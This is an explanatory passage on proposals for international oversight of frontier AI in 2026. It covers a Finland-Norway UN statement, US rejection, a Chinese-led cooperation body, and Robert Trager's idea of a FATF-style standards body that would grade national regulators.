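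Other governments want more. On September 21, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement asking UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification" and convene governments when AI reaches defined levels of capability. The statement was endorsed by 22 political leaders. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The next day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron said at the same meeting that countries must build the capacity to audit models themselves.

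Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*. China already has its own organization. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The UN's AI forum is due to meet next in May 2027.

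Robert Trager, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope of a binding treaty between Washington and Beijing at present. *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), a Greek translation of his *Foreign Affairs* essay, proposes an international standards body instead. A Bulgarian summary, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, explains that the body would judge whether each government regulates its developers properly, rather than send inspectors into companies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) judges governments' controls on money laundering in much the same way. Banks avoid countries on the FATF's grey and black lists, and about 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards. Members of the AI body would similarly trade AI technology only with countries that met its standards.

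Trager thinks governments could set this up within months, and it would require much less of them than admitting foreign inspectors. It could expose a country with weak laws or an idle regulator. It would be poor at finding a secret government project, because the regulator under review would work for the government hiding it. The threat to withhold technology would also have limited force against China, which already cannot buy the best American chips.
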